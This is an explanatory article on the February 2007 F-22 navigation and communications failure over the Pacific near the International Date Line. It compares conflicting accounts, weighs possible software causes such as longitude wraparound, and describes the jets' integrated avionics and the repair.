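# The F-22 navigation failure at the International Date Line, February 2007

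## The flight from Hawaii and what the pilots lost

In February 2007, American F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Okinawa on the aircraft's first overseas deployment lost their navigation and some of their communications over the Pacific. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Lockheed Martin, the F-22's main builder, had a software fix ready within days, and the jets then completed the trip. The failure began at or near the International Date Line, and most retellings blame the line. Lockheed denied the connection, and no known public document from the company or the Air Force gives the cause. The incident has become a stock example of software failing in an unexpected place, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre used it in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons.

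### The squadron and the route

The F-22 Raptor is a single-seat stealth fighter that the US Air Force bought to replace the F-15. The Air Force declared it ready for combat in December 2005, according to Sherburne's *Raptors ready for first overseas deployment* (2007). The 27th Fighter Squadron, from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, had taken its jets to Utah and Alaska but never out of the country. It was now sending twelve F-22s and more than 250 people to Kadena Air Base on Okinawa, as part of a regular rotation of aircraft to the Pacific. DefenceTalk's *F-22 begins first overseas deployment* (2007) reported that all twelve landed at Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii on 7 February. They were expected to leave for Japan on the 9th, according to The Honolulu Advertiser.

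Hickam to Kadena is roughly 4,000 nautical miles, or about 12 hours of flying. A fighter can't go nearly that far on its own fuel, so tankers fly with the fighters and refuel them repeatedly. Guertin's *A Typical Monday Morning* gives a pilot's description of how the Air Force arranged a later crossing, over the Atlantic. Six F-22s shared two tankers, three jets to each. Two spare jets flew with them for the first stretch in case one of the six had to drop out, and two more stayed near the home base to help in an emergency. Nobody has published the 2007 formation in that detail. If it was similar, the twelve jets did not cross as a single group, which would help explain some of the conflicting numbers below.

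The route from Hawaii to Okinawa crosses the International Date Line, an agreed line in the Pacific with one calendar date on its eastern side and the next date on its western side. An aircraft flying west across it on a Saturday passes into Sunday. The line bends around national territories, but on this route it follows the 180th meridian, where degrees west end and degrees east begin, so the F-22s were due to cross both in the same place. Thompson (2007), in *F-22 Raptor software problem*, a post to an online group for programmers, insisted on distinguishing the two. The calendar changes at the date line, while longitude changes sign at the 180th meridian. On a westbound jet, a computer that stores longitude as a signed number has to handle a jump from about −180 to about +180.

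### Out and back

The jets left Hickam on Saturday 10 February, Hawaii time. Air Force officials told Time that "anomalies" began to affect the jets' Global Positioning System (GPS) equipment and communications links about a third of the way through the flight. This fits reports of a failure at the date line, because the shortest route from Hickam to Kadena crosses the 180th meridian about 31 per cent of the way along, some 1,250 nautical miles out. However, the location alone does not establish what caused the fault.

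One pilot contacted Lockheed Martin from the air to try to solve the problem. Several pilots tried to restart their systems, but the Air Force said this didn't work. The group then turned round and followed its tankers, which Time identifies as KC-135s, back to Hickam, where every aircraft landed safely. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that the Air Force later described returning with the tankers as a safety precaution.

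The Air Force released its explanation in pieces. On 11 February its statement on Okinawa, carried in Reuters' *U.S. delays F-22 Raptor fighters arrival in Japan* (2007), attributed the return only to "operational reasons". *U.S. delays F-22 Raptors arrival in Japan* (Shamim, 2007) reported that Hickam had acknowledged an issue with the navigation system by the next day. A fuller release followed from the 13th Air Force, the headquarters at Hickam responsible for the F-22s while they were in the Pacific. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) quotes its commander, Lt. Gen. Chip Utterback, who called the fault "a minor issue" and said the jets would stay put until he was confident in their navigation. When FlightGlobal asked about rumours of a link to the date line, the Air Force refused to discuss specific systems or locations, citing operational security. The contact with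 Lockheed and the failed restarts became public only later.

The F-22s reached Kadena, on Okinawa, on their second attempt. An Air Force news item, *First F-22 Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), dates the arrival of the first two jets to 16 February. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an official story written at the base, reports that ten arrived on the 17th and 18th. Together these make the full twelve, unless the news item used the American date for a landing on the 17th in Okinawa, in which case the ten may include the first two. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all twelve were there by the middle of the month. According to *Raptors return from historic deployment* (DeMayo, 2007), the squadron flew more than 685 sorties from Kadena before the first jets got home on 11 May.

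### What failed and what kept working

The 13th Air Force admitted only to a software problem in the navigation system. The Air Force later said that a "navigation anomaly" had disabled several computer systems on each affected jet, crippling navigation and hindering communications. Time similarly reported that the pilots lost GPS and communications links. Lockheed and the Air Force maintained that the rest of the aircraft's equipment had worked flawlessly, according to a 5 March Orlando Sentinel article by Richard Burnett and Chris Cobbs, which the blog post *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More* (2007) reproduces.

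The longest list of losses comes from Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force major general, whom the CNN anchor John Roberts interviewed on 24 February. The fullest transcript is in *That Deaf, Dumb, and Blind Jet* (2007), a post signed "Ward" on the military blog DefenseTech. Shepperd said that "all systems dumped" at the date line, and he named navigation, part of the communications and the fuel systems. A few minutes later he said that the pilots had no communications, no navigation and no attitude reference, the instrument information that shows how the aircraft is tilted relative to the horizon. His two statements about communications conflict, and the call to Lockheed is evidence against the second, at least for one jet. Even if a tanker relayed the call, the pilot needed a working radio to reach the tanker.

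The jets cannot literally have lost "all systems", because they flew home. The F-22 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In older designs, as BAE Systems' *What are fly-by-wire systems* explains, levers, rods, cables and pulleys did that work. Most fly-by-wire systems have three or four parallel channels so that a single fault cannot take away control. In December 2004, however, an F-22 crashed on the runway at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada after a power interruption of less than a second knocked out all three of the sensor units that measure the aircraft's rotation. The pilot ejected. According to Air Combat Command's *F/A-22 accident report released*, an F-22 in that state is "unflyable". Over the Pacific in 2007, the pilots flew for hours behind their tankers and then landed normally, so the flight-control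 computers and their sensors were working. Roberts was therefore wrong at least about those computers when he told his viewers that computers ran the flight controls and had become "useless".

The engines must also have kept drawing fuel all the way back. If the "fuel systems" Shepperd mentioned did fail, the fault was most likely in the computers that measure and manage the fuel, or in the displays that show it. This is an inference, since no one else mentions fuel.

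Shepperd's claim about attitude is harder to judge, and it matters more for how dangerous the flight was. *F-22 cockpit display system* (Bailey, 1994) describes the F-22 as the first aircraft in which electronic displays replaced every instrument. A pilot whose displays went blank would have no mechanical horizon, so the claim is not absurd. But a GPS fault alone would not take away the attitude reference. *Lockheed F-22 Raptor* (Brower, 2001) lists the inertial reference system, which senses the aircraft's own motion without satellites, as a separate subsystem from the one that handles GPS and the radios. The fault would have had to reach the inertial system too, or the computers that drive the displays. The jet could still have been controllable in that case, since the flight controls had their own rotation sensors. No official statement or news report from the time supports Shepperd's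 claim.

### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts written within a few weeks of the flight differ on basic facts, including how many aircraft were involved. IT World Canada has the most useful version, citing a spokesman for Air Combat Command, which equips the Air Force's fighter units. He said that a dozen jets were on their way, six malfunctioned, and the whole squadron turned back, which explains why six and twelve are the most common figures. Aviation Week's *Navigation computer problems force F-22s to return to Hawaii* also reports that twelve turned back, while another Aviation Week report says that the leading four had to abort as they reached the date line. That figure could also be right if the jets were flying in groups and the first group had the problem first.

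Stars and Stripes' *Glitch further delays arrival of F-22A Raptors to Kadena* (2007) reported that nine jets took off. The 13th Air Force's release, reproduced in DefenceTalk's *F-22A deployment to Kadena delayed*, is consistent with that figure. It confirms that all the aircraft that departed came back, but does not give their number. The whole deployment was twelve jets, so three could still have been on the ground at Hickam, although the Air Combat Command spokesman said all twelve were in the air. Eight is the weakest figure, because it comes from Roberts, who had said six a moment earlier. Six jets and two spares, as on Guertin's crossing, would make eight, but that is a guess.

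The two dates are much easier. Okinawa is 19 hours ahead of Hawaii, so from five o'clock on Saturday morning at Hickam it was already Sunday at Kadena. Johnson, writing at Kadena, dates the fault to 11 February. The release from Hickam has the 10th. (The jets themselves, once over the line, were in Sunday too.)

The KC-10, a larger tanker than the KC-135, seems to appear in accounts of the flight because of a photograph. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprinted part of the CNN interview beside a picture of a KC-10 refuelling an F-22, captioned "Life saver". Nothing links the picture to this flight. KC-135s were certainly used on the second attempt, as Kadena Air Base's *Refueling the Raptor* shows one refuelling an F-22 over Iwo Jima on 18 February.

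| Detail | Versions | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 (Aviation Week), 6 or 8 (CNN), 9 (Stars and Stripes), 12 (FlightGlobal) | Six malfunctioned; probably all twelve turned back, the leading four first |
| Date | 10 February (Hickam), 11 February (Johnson) | Same day, in two time zones |
| Tankers | KC-135 (Time), KC-10 (Defense Industry Daily's photograph) | KC-135 |
| Seriousness | "A minor issue" (Utterback), "a serious problem" (Shepperd) | Time zones do not help here; it depends on what the pilots lost |

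On that last row, Utterback was in a better position to know than the other general. The jets were his responsibility, they were parked at his headquarters, and his staff could talk to the pilots. But he also had reasons to play the fault down. John Pike, a defence researcher quoted in the Sentinel, thought the flight was meant to "show off" the F-22 to the Japanese. The fault was minor only in the sense that engineers could fix it quickly. It held up the deployment for a week and led the Air Force to change the software on its whole fleet of 87 jets. Lockheed's spokesman also called it minor, and had an even clearer interest in doing so.

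Shepperd was an outside commentator speaking two weeks after the event, and he did not tell viewers where his information came from. The press reports quote no pilot describing the failure from the cockpit, so there is little to check his account against, yet his was the version that spread. Within a day, mgh02114's *Software Bug Halts F-22 Flight*, posted on the technology site Slashdot, cited CNN for the claim that every fighter had completely lost all navigation and communications, although Shepperd had first described the loss as "part of their communications". In April, Clarke (2007), in *Crossing International Date line causes F-22 Jet Problems*, sent DefenseTech's summary of the broadcast, including the claim about fuel systems, to a mailing list for people interested in precise clocks. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2007) gave a milder account, in which some pilots restarted their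 systems successfully, but it named no source and contradicts the Air Force.

### Could the Air Force have lost aircraft?

Shepperd warned that the pilots would have been in real trouble if they had lost their tankers or met bad weather. Guertin's Atlantic flight is a reasonable test of the warning about weather. He was about 200 nautical miles from Atlantic City, at night, when an electrical failure darkened his cockpit. He lost his navigation, most of his displays and his outside lights, and he had to shut down one of his two engines. A wingman led him back. Guertin stayed in formation as they descended through a layer of cloud, lost his radio over the airfield, and landed by catching a cable on the runway.

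A pilot in close formation can judge his own tilt from the aircraft beside him. So even if there had been cloud over Hawaii in 2007, the Air Force need not have lost a jet, as long as each affected pilot had a tanker or a working F-22 to follow. Leading the jets back would have been harder in some ways than Guertin's return, because up to six would have needed a leader at the same time, after a much longer flight.

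Separation was the more serious risk. Guertin, who was far closer to land than the F-22s, wrote that his wingman was his only chance of reaching the airfield. An F-22 pilot alone at the date line with no navigation would have had to cross about 1,250 nautical miles of water to reach Hickam. The shortest route crosses the line within about 150 nautical miles of Midway Atoll, which has a runway, but an atoll is small and hard to find by eye. Shepperd himself thought the pilots would probably have found the Hawaiian Islands, and he pointed out that fighters on these crossings always carry enough fuel to land somewhere. That fuel might not be enough for a pilot who could not fly straight to the runway.

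A jet would very likely have been lost if its pilot had been alone, in cloud and without an attitude reference all at once. A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon and cannot rely on his sense of balance instead. None of the accounts suggests that any jet came close to being separated from its tanker that day, and only Shepperd reported that the attitude reference was missing.

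## What in the software may have failed

No known Air Force statement describes the failure more specifically than as a fault in the navigation software. Time reported that the jets' 1.7 million lines of code had no instructions for handling the International Date Line, but it named no source. In an Orlando Sentinel article reproduced in *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More*, Lockheed officials disputed that the software had mishandled the date line and called it a coincidence that the fault appeared there. Andrew Kornecki, an expert on navigation software at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the newspaper that the cause might be the date line or "some other glitch that they don't want to tell the public about".

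The Air Force said that engineers found the problem within hours, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. But in April Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reported that neither the Air Force nor Lockheed had explained the failure. Outsiders have mostly blamed either the change of date or the jump in longitude, but if Lockheed was right, the cause was unrelated to where the jets were.

### The memo of 12 February

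The most detailed account of the cause is a numbered memo of unknown origin, which someone posted anonymously in the Slashdot discussion that mgh02114 started. It is dated two days after the flight and addressed to "CC", the Air Force's abbreviation for a commander. According to the memo, the software of the GINS, a unit that combines GPS with inertial sensors, had a fault that arose when the aircraft passed between east and west longitude, and two avionics laboratories had already reproduced it.

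If the memo is genuine, it nearly settles the question. A second copy appeared in *why we have backups* (2007), a post on a forum for light-aircraft pilots. The poster wrote that the memo had "crossed my desk". That copy stops halfway and leaves out the flight leader's name, but it has a subject line that the Slashdot copy lacks, so probably neither poster copied the other.

Several of the memo's details are right. It calls one of the two laboratories the AIL, which matches Boeing's Avionics Integration Lab in Seattle, described in Lockheed Martin (2002). It credits "NG" with developing a fix, and *Northrop Grumman plans drop-in replacements for US Air Force next-generation navigation system* (Host, 2019) confirms that Northrop Grumman supplied the F-22's navigation unit. The Slashdot copy names the flight leader as Lt. Col. Tolliver, who was the squadron's commander. A hoaxer could have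 looked all of this up, but the call to Lockheed during the flight would have been harder to invent. The forum post says the flight was "a couple of weeks ago", which dates the post to late February, and The Honolulu Advertiser did not report the call until 5 March.

The memo also describes six jets, all of which failed, and two more about an hour behind them that turned back before the line. That total of eight is evidence that not all twelve were in the air.

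The memo is probably genuine, but nobody has confirmed it. So it is worth asking how each explanation would fare without it.

### The change of date

The most popular early explanation was that the software mishandled the change of date. *International Date Line Air Data Computer Bug* (Milt, 2007), posted to a flight-testing forum on 22 February, two days before the CNN interview, repeated a rumour that the software could not move its date forward by 24 hours. StrategyPage also blamed the routines that change the date. *Time* wrote that GPS receivers need the precise time and date, and that the date changes at the line.

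GPS receivers need precise time because they work out their position from how long the satellites' signals take to arrive, but they do not use local time. A text on GPS equipment hosted by SatSleuth defines GPS time as a continuous count. *GPS and Leap Seconds* (McCarthy and Klepczynski, 1999) explains that this count is not adjusted even for leap seconds, the occasional one-second corrections to civil time. A receiver converts GPS time into Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which military pilots call Zulu time and which is the same on both sides of the date line. The U.S. Navy's *T-45C TS, ADV & IUT ENG-24* (1998), a set of training notes for a jet with a similar GPS and inertial unit, tells instructors that the time on the unit's display should match Zulu.

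Engineers raised this objection almost at once. On comp.lang.ada, the programmers' group where Thompson posted, Peter Koch could not see why anyone would use calendar time for anything except display. Simon Wright could imagine a task that had to run every quarter-hour in local time, but not on a military aircraft. Thompson replied that the quarter-hours fall at the same moments in UTC. In a letter to Aviation Week, *Blame Navigation Software*, a reader pointed out that UTC is standard procedure and suspected the calculation of latitude or longitude instead. Another reader, in the letter *Boneheaded Oversight?*, also in Aviation Week, expressed disbelief that the date line could be to blame.

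Bob Spooner, in the same Ada discussion, suggested that a navigation computer might calculate velocity by dividing the change in position by the change in time, so a sudden jump in time could push some value out of range and crash the program. A rough calculation gives this idea little support. A cruising jet covers about 2 km in 8 seconds. If its clock jumped forward by a day in that interval, the computer would divide 2 km by 86,408 seconds and get a speed of about 2 centimetres per second. That is badly wrong but unlikely to be out of range, because the computer has to handle speeds that low whenever the jet is parked.

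The jets had also crossed five time zones between Virginia and Hawaii. If the navigation software had depended on local time, its clock would have been set back five times by then, apparently without trouble. The date could have caused the failure only if a programmer had made the software work out the local date from the jet's position and use it in a calculation that didn't need it.

### The jump in longitude

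Thompson suspected that the error came at the 180th meridian, where the longitude jumps. Koch agreed that this made "far more sense". iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* and The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* gave the same explanation without saying what it was based on.

The trouble began about a third of the way through the flight, roughly where the route crosses the 180th meridian. The memo's timing, about four hours after take-off, is also consistent with a fault at the meridian, which the jets would have reached after about three and three-quarter hours at the average speed of a 12-hour crossing.

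The jump in longitude at ±180° is a well-known hazard in navigation. *A Non-singular Horizontal Position Representation* (Gade, 2010) lists it among the properties of longitude that can cause large errors in many standard algorithms. The hypothetical example below shows how a wraparound error could arise; the F-22's actual bug has not been published.

Suppose that a jet flying west at 25° north passes from −179.99° to +179.99° in 8 seconds. It has really moved −0.02°, or about 2 km. A program that simply subtracts the old longitude from the new one gets:

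179.99 − (−179.99) = +359.98°

At that latitude, 359.98° is about 36,300 km. To cover it in 8 seconds, the jet would have to fly east at about 4,500 km per second, roughly 1.5 per cent of the speed of light. A computer that updates its position more often would calculate an even higher speed, because it would divide almost the same false distance by a shorter time.

The standard correction takes one line. If *d* is the result of the subtraction, the true change is:

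((*d* + 180) mod 360) − 180

Here "mod 360" means the remainder after dividing by 360. Adding 180 to 359.98 gives 539.98, which leaves a remainder of 179.98. Subtracting 180 then gives −0.02°, which is right.

Even this line can fail on an eastbound crossing, where *d* is −359.98 and adding 180 gives −179.98. The remainder must be +180.02 for the answer to be right, but some programming languages return −179.98, which makes the final result −359.98°. A programmer who tested only the westbound crossing would miss this error. NASA's *Atmospheric Case 16*, a standard test for flight simulators, has a simulated F-16 circle the point where the equator meets the 180th meridian, so that its longitude wraps in both directions.

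A false jump of 360° could disable a navigation system in more than one way. The software might check that each value lies within a plausible range. According to an article that Clarke cites, 80 to 85 per cent of the F-22's code was in Ada, a language that can perform such checks automatically while a program runs. When a value fails a check, Ada raises an error, and that part of the program stops unless the programmers have written code to handle the error.

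The other likely place for the failure is the filter that blends the GPS and inertial positions. It predicts the jet's position and compares the prediction with each new GPS reading. If the prediction is still at −179.99° when GPS reports +179.99°, they appear to disagree by almost a full circle. A filter with strict error checks would reject the reading as faulty, and after enough rejections it might declare the whole unit failed. One with looser checks would accept the reading and corrupt its estimates of speed and tilt, which could take much longer to recover from.

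Obry (2010), in *About the F-22 software bug*, asked the Ada group what had gone wrong. Dennis Lee Bieber remembered it as a problem with position data wrapping around at 180°. The others mostly argued about how to represent longitude in code. Martin complained that many systems allow both −180 and +180, which are the same meridian, and said that he always converted one into the other. Dmitry Kazakov thought the more basic problem was that longitudes have no true order. A program can test whether two of them are equal, but "greater than" has no fixed meaning on a circle, so he would have banned that comparison.

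The F-22's builders missed this familiar hazard partly because programmers often skip the case when it is unlikely to arise. Keith (2007), who worked with data from ships, admitted in *F-22 Raptor stumped by International Date Line* that calculations across the boundary were often too much trouble to code properly, though he added that his software was not critical. The fault could have been in the F-22's software for years, since this was the aircraft's first overseas deployment. JPWoodruff, on comp.lang.ada, instead attributed the fault to a later software change, assuming that some F-22 must have crossed the line safely before.

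According to the memo, laboratories had tested flights over the date line and the poles and found no problem, but most of those tests used simulated GINS inputs. The fault appeared only when engineers tested with the real GINS hardware and software. If the memo is right, Time's claim that the code contained nothing about the date line is wrong, or at least too simple. The earlier tests also weaken the complaint of Winslow Wheeler, a defence analyst who told Government Executive that the F-22's problems "should have been known and fixed years ago". Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester until 2005, was more forgiving in the same article, and thought it almost impossible to test such complex software thoroughly.

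A more technical objection is that inertial navigation software often stores position, as Gade notes, in a rotation matrix, a table of numbers whose values don't jump at 180° longitude. A GINS built that way would not need to subtract longitudes to track its position. But it would still have to convert that position into longitude for the other computers, and the error could occur in that conversion.

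Makers of aircraft equipment have continued to encounter problems near 180° longitude. Collins Aerospace (2020) told customers about a software update for one of its civil satellite-navigation receivers that addressed a time offset and the receiver's position near 180° west.

### A fault unrelated to position

Lockheed's denial implies a fault of this kind. Such a fault is plausible, because time alone can make software fail on many aircraft at once. In June 2019 a number of aircraft lost GPS because their Collins receivers misread an update about leap seconds, as Flying's *Collins GPS & ADS-B Receivers Struck By Failure Modes* reported. The failure did not depend on where the aircraft were.

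The obvious candidate is a timer that starts when the pilot switches the jet on, but the same jets' flight to Hawaii three days earlier is evidence against it. A 24-bit millisecond counter runs out after about 4 hours and 40 minutes. If six pilots started up together and spent 40 minutes on the ground, their timers would all run out about four hours into the flight. Hickam is more than 2,000 nautical miles from the American mainland, so even at 500 knots the last leg of the earlier flight took over four hours, and such a timer should have run out then.

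A fault tied to the clock rather than to the start-up time is harder to rule out. GPS counts time in weeks, and each week ends at almost exactly midnight UTC at the end of Saturday, which is 2 p.m. Saturday in Hawaii. The flight was on a Saturday, so if the jets took off at about 10 a.m., the GPS week would have ended about four hours later, when they were close to the date line. Fighters based in Virginia would seldom be in the air at that moment, 7 p.m. Saturday there, so such a bug could have gone unnoticed. However, the two jets flying an hour behind should have failed at the same moment as the other six, and the memo mentions no failure on them.

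Without the memo, the fault's timing is weaker evidence against coincidence than it looks. "About a third of the way" could mean three to five hours into a 12-hour flight. A fault equally likely to occur at any time would have a one in six chance of falling in that window. If the fault came within a quarter of an hour of the line, as the memo and most press accounts suggest, the chance falls to one in 24.

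### What the restarts reveal

The Air Force, Government Executive and Shepperd, in the interview that Defense Industry Daily excerpted, all said that restarting the systems in flight did not work. According to the memo, Lockheed's engineers also had the pilots reset the date and time, so they evidently thought the clock worth checking, but that did not work either. The pilots tried again on the way home after recrossing the line, without success. The faults cleared only when the crews shut the jets down completely at Hickam and started them up from cold.

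Two accounts of the restarts differ. StrategyPage wrote that restarting worked for some pilots. Bieber had the impression that a restart worked once the jets had crossed back, but he was speaking from memory three years later and had not heard that the jets followed their tankers. Air Force statements quoted in the press do not cover where the pilots tried restarting, or whether they tried again east of the line.

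The possible causes would respond to a restart differently:

| Possible fault | Restart west of the line | Restart after recrossing | Full shutdown at Hickam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fails only at the moment the date or longitude changes | Works | Works | Works |
| Software cannot handle any eastern longitude | Fails | Works | Works |
| Crossing leaves a bad value in memory that a restart does not erase | Fails | Fails | Works |
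| Timer since start-up runs out, and a restart does not reset it | Fails | Fails | Works |
| *Result according to the memo* | *Failed* | *Failed* | *Worked* |

The memo's results fit either a bad value left in memory or a timer that kept running. They rule out the simplest wraparound error, in which the software fails once at 180° and recovers as soon as it restarts. Bieber's version would point to software that could not handle eastern longitudes, where the F-22 squadron had never been. StrategyPage's mixed results fit none of the rows well, unless the pilots restarted different equipment.

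A restart in the air could also fail for reasons unrelated to the original bug. On the ground, an inertial unit starts from a standstill at a known position. In flight, it has to calculate its speed and tilt while the jet is moving, which might be difficult even for a unit that was working properly before the restart. The failed restarts are therefore weaker evidence about the original bug than they seem.

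### How likely each explanation is

Lockheed's denial is the best reason for doubting the longitude explanation, but the denial may have been a narrow one. The Sentinel's reporters described the theory to the company as a problem with the date line. If the real fault was in longitude, an official could have denied that and been technically right. The memo also describes the failure as "coincidental with" the crossing, meaning at the same time. If officials used similar wording, it could have been misread as "by chance" before it reached the newspaper. This is speculation, and Lockheed may simply have been telling the truth, though it was also protecting the reputation of its most expensive product.

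A longitude error is by far the most likely cause. Without the memo, its probability would be perhaps 75 per cent, because the location fits, the mechanism is well understood and the F-22 had never made the crossing before. With the memo, about 90 per cent seems fair. Most of the remaining probability is for a fault unrelated to position, probably one tied to the clock. The change of date, still the popular explanation, has a probability of no more than a few per cent.

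## How one fault disabled several systems, and how it was repaired

A longitude error would explain why the pilots lost navigation, but not why they also lost communications. In most fighters of the time, each function had its own computer, so a fault in the navigation computer usually did not affect the others. The F-22 was the first American military aircraft to abandon that arrangement completely, according to *Lockheed F-22 Raptor*.

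### The shared computers

The F-22 has integrated avionics, a design in which radar, navigation, communications and other functions share computers and data. Two central computers, the common integrated processors (CIPs), do most of the processing. Each is about the size of a large bread box, according to *F-22 Raptor Avionics*, a description on the GlobalSecurity website. A CIP has 66 slots for plug-in modules, and many of the modules are interchangeable. A module can work on radar or navigation, depending on the program loaded into it.

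The data-processing modules all run the same operating system. They also share the Avionics System Manager, a program that allocates memory and processors, monitors the modules, and coordinates how functions start and stop. The CIPs also encrypt radio messages and draw the cockpit displays. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *F-35 jet fighters to take integrated avionics to a whole new level* describes this arrangement as "one point of control" for the mission systems.

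The designers planned for hardware failures. If a module acting as a UHF radio fails, the CIP loads the radio program into a compatible module to restore the radio, as Machine Design's *Raptor Rolls into Production* explains. This protects the pilot against battle damage or a burnt-out chip, but not against an error in the program, because the replacement module runs the same program on the same data and produces the same error.

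The flight control computers are separate from the CIPs. They sit in their own racks and exchange data with the CIPs over a standard military data link. Other racks outside the CIPs hold the controllers for the aircraft's machinery, probably including the fuel pumps.

### How the fault could have spread

No one has published an account of how the fault spread through these systems. The table separates what the design documents establish from guesswork.

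| System | Documented design | Inferred step in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Software combines GPS and inertial positions | A false longitude corrupted the combined position or stopped the program |
| Communications | Radios and GPS belong to one subsystem, which can shut down on its own | The subsystem shut down, or some radios lost the GPS time |
| Fuel displays | The CIPs draw the displays, using shared data about the aircraft | A program that feeds the displays stopped |
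| Flight control | Separate computers, linked to the CIPs | Nothing harmful crossed the link |

The simplest explanation is that the communication, navigation and identification subsystem, or CNI, shut down as a unit. GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2004) uses a CNI shutdown as an example of a partial failure, in which everything else keeps working. Such a shutdown would be enough to explain the official account, in which the jets lost navigation and had trouble communicating.

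A loss of GPS time could also have disabled some of the radios. The F-22 carries Have Quick, a system that resists jamming by hopping between frequencies. Radios need the same time to hop together, and they often get it from GPS. Ordinary voice radio would still have worked, which would fit Shepperd's first description ("part of their communications") and the call to Lockheed.

Only a wider failure would explain his longer list, which includes fuel systems and attitude. Programs throughout the avionics read the same navigation data, so an impossible longitude could have stopped several of them. Alternatively, the whole avionics system could have shut down. GAO reported that this was still happening about once every 25 hours in testing in early 2004. A restart would normally clear such a shutdown, but not if the programs read the same bad value again when they restarted.

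The failure of inertial navigation is harder to explain. *F-22 Raptor Avionics* describes two inertial units, connected to separate data buses to keep their measurements independent. The pilots should have been able to navigate by either one without GPS. Separate wiring does not help, however, if both units run the same faulty software or if the fault is in a program that handles the output of both. Such a fault may also have put the flight controls at some risk. The same description calls the inertial units the only completely reliable source of data when the jet's nose is more than 30 degrees above its direction of travel, an angle it might reach in a dogfight but never comes near while cruising behind a tanker.

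### How stable the software was before 2007

The F-22's avionics had a poor record in testing. In its report for 2003, *F/A-22 Raptor*, DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, blamed the electronic warfare and CNI (communications, navigation and identification) subsystems for seriously slowing the test flights. (The Air Force called the jet the F/A-22 for a few years.) The programme had to dedicate one aircraft to stability testing, and some of the fixes created new software problems.

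The Air Force used two measures of stability in succession. The results come from GAO's 2004 report:

| Measure | What counted as a failure | Target | Result by January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between instability events | Software failures that forced the pilot to restart the avionics or one subsystem | 20 hours | About 67% of the target, or roughly 13 hours |
| Mean time between avionics anomalies | The same, plus hardware failures and some lesser software failures | 5 hours | 2.7 hours, or 54% of the target |

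The Air Force changed measures in July 2003. Its test officials told GAO that the old measure focused too narrowly on software, and that efficient operational testing required at least five hours between anomalies. The programme missed the new target by more than the old one, so the change did not make the target easier to meet. Congress also adopted the five-hour figure, and withheld $136 million until the Pentagon certified that the jets met it.

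Lockheed had 231 open avionics problem reports in September 2003, and the CNI accounted for nearly 36 per cent of them. Most of the 231 were about functions that did not work properly, and only 25 were about stability.

The figures then improved quickly. Flight International reported that operational testing began on 29 April 2004, a month late. In *The F/A-22, in Fire and Flak* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005), Ralph Heath, who had run the programme for Lockheed, put the average time between avionics failures at "between 10 and 20" hours. He also said the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief no longer thought the number needed tracking, which may be why no public figure exists for early 2007.

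Official testers were less satisfied than Heath. In March 2005 GAO reported that avionics reliability still needed improvement, and that the Pentagon had made stable avionics software a condition of full production. DOT&E's report for 2005, *F/A-22*, listed 351 deficiencies of all kinds. Its report for 2006, *F-22A*, still rated the jet "not operationally suitable", meaning roughly that it was too unreliable and too hard to maintain. In tests during the 2007 fiscal year the F-22 averaged 1.73 hours between critical failures, according to a later DOT&E report. That figure covers more than software and can't be compared with Heath's.

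The builders had already decided to move the CNI from the CIPs to its own processor. Trimble, in *Troublesome communications, navigation and identification module to be replaced*, reported that the redesign was meant to improve stability and make room for a new data link. Installation was due to start in 2008, so the jets over the Pacific almost certainly had the original CNI, which shared the CIPs with other systems.

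This record makes it plausible that a CNI fault could disable several functions, but it doesn't explain the failure at the date line. At the early 2004 rate of one complete shutdown every 25 hours, twelve jets flying for 12 hours each would have had about six shutdowns. These would have been scattered along the route, and restarts would have cleared most of them.

No one could have predicted the fault from the average failure rates either, because those rates measure how often software fails in the places where people fly it. A calculation that goes wrong only at 180° longitude would not fail during thousands of hours of flight over Nevada and California.

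### Identical jets and different tankers

Random failures would hardly ever affect a whole group of jets at once. If each jet had an anomaly every 2.7 hours on average, the bad figure from January 2004, a given jet would have about a 9 per cent chance of one in any quarter of an hour. The chance of all six jets in a group having one in the same quarter of an hour would be about one in two million. If the six jets in the anonymous memo failed together, they must have had a common cause.

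Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate systems. Flying in a group protects pilots against most breakdowns, because a jet with a broken radio can follow one with a working radio, but it doesn't protect them against a software fault that every jet shares. The F-22s in the group all had the same error and reached the date line within minutes of each other. According to the memo, the two jets an hour behind avoided the failure only because they turned back before the line.

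In the Nellis crash of December 2004, a single power interruption disabled all three rotation sensors, which made it a common-mode failure within one aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Flight control system problem caused F/A-22 crash* (2005) reports that the pilot had no automatic warning. He had tested the system successfully before the interruption and, following official guidance, believed the power had stayed on.

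The tankers were a good backup mainly because their navigation equipment did not share the F-22's software. The Register pointed out that the equipment was less advanced than the F-22's, but its age mattered less, and the Air Force had been flying KC-135s across the Pacific for decades. A thirteenth F-22 would have been a much worse guide. Having the tankers to follow was largely luck, since they were there to supply fuel. A future aircraft that could cross the ocean without refuelling might have nobody to follow.

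### The repair

Accounts of how long the repair took range from hours to a week, mostly because some give the time taken to find the fault and others the time taken to fix it. The Air Force said engineers found the fault within hours. Time reported that Lockheed had a patch within 48 hours, which would be around Monday 12 February. Shepperd gave the same figure and credited "tiger teams", emergency groups of specialists. Lockheed's spokesman told IT World Canada that the company identified the problem "in a matter of days", but he was probably including the time taken to fix it.

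The engineers then had to install the patch in the jets. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed was rushing it to Hawaii, and according to Cole, the Air Force was still updating the software on the 13th. Test flights followed, and the first two jets landed at Kadena on 16 February. Allowing for a 12-hour flight and the 19-hour time difference, they probably left Hickam on the 15th, five days after the failure. The ten that landed on the 17th and 18th probably left on the 16th and 17th. Aviation Week's headline, *F-22s Stuck for a Week in Hawaii*, is therefore accurate for the last jets to leave but slightly overstates the delay for the first two.

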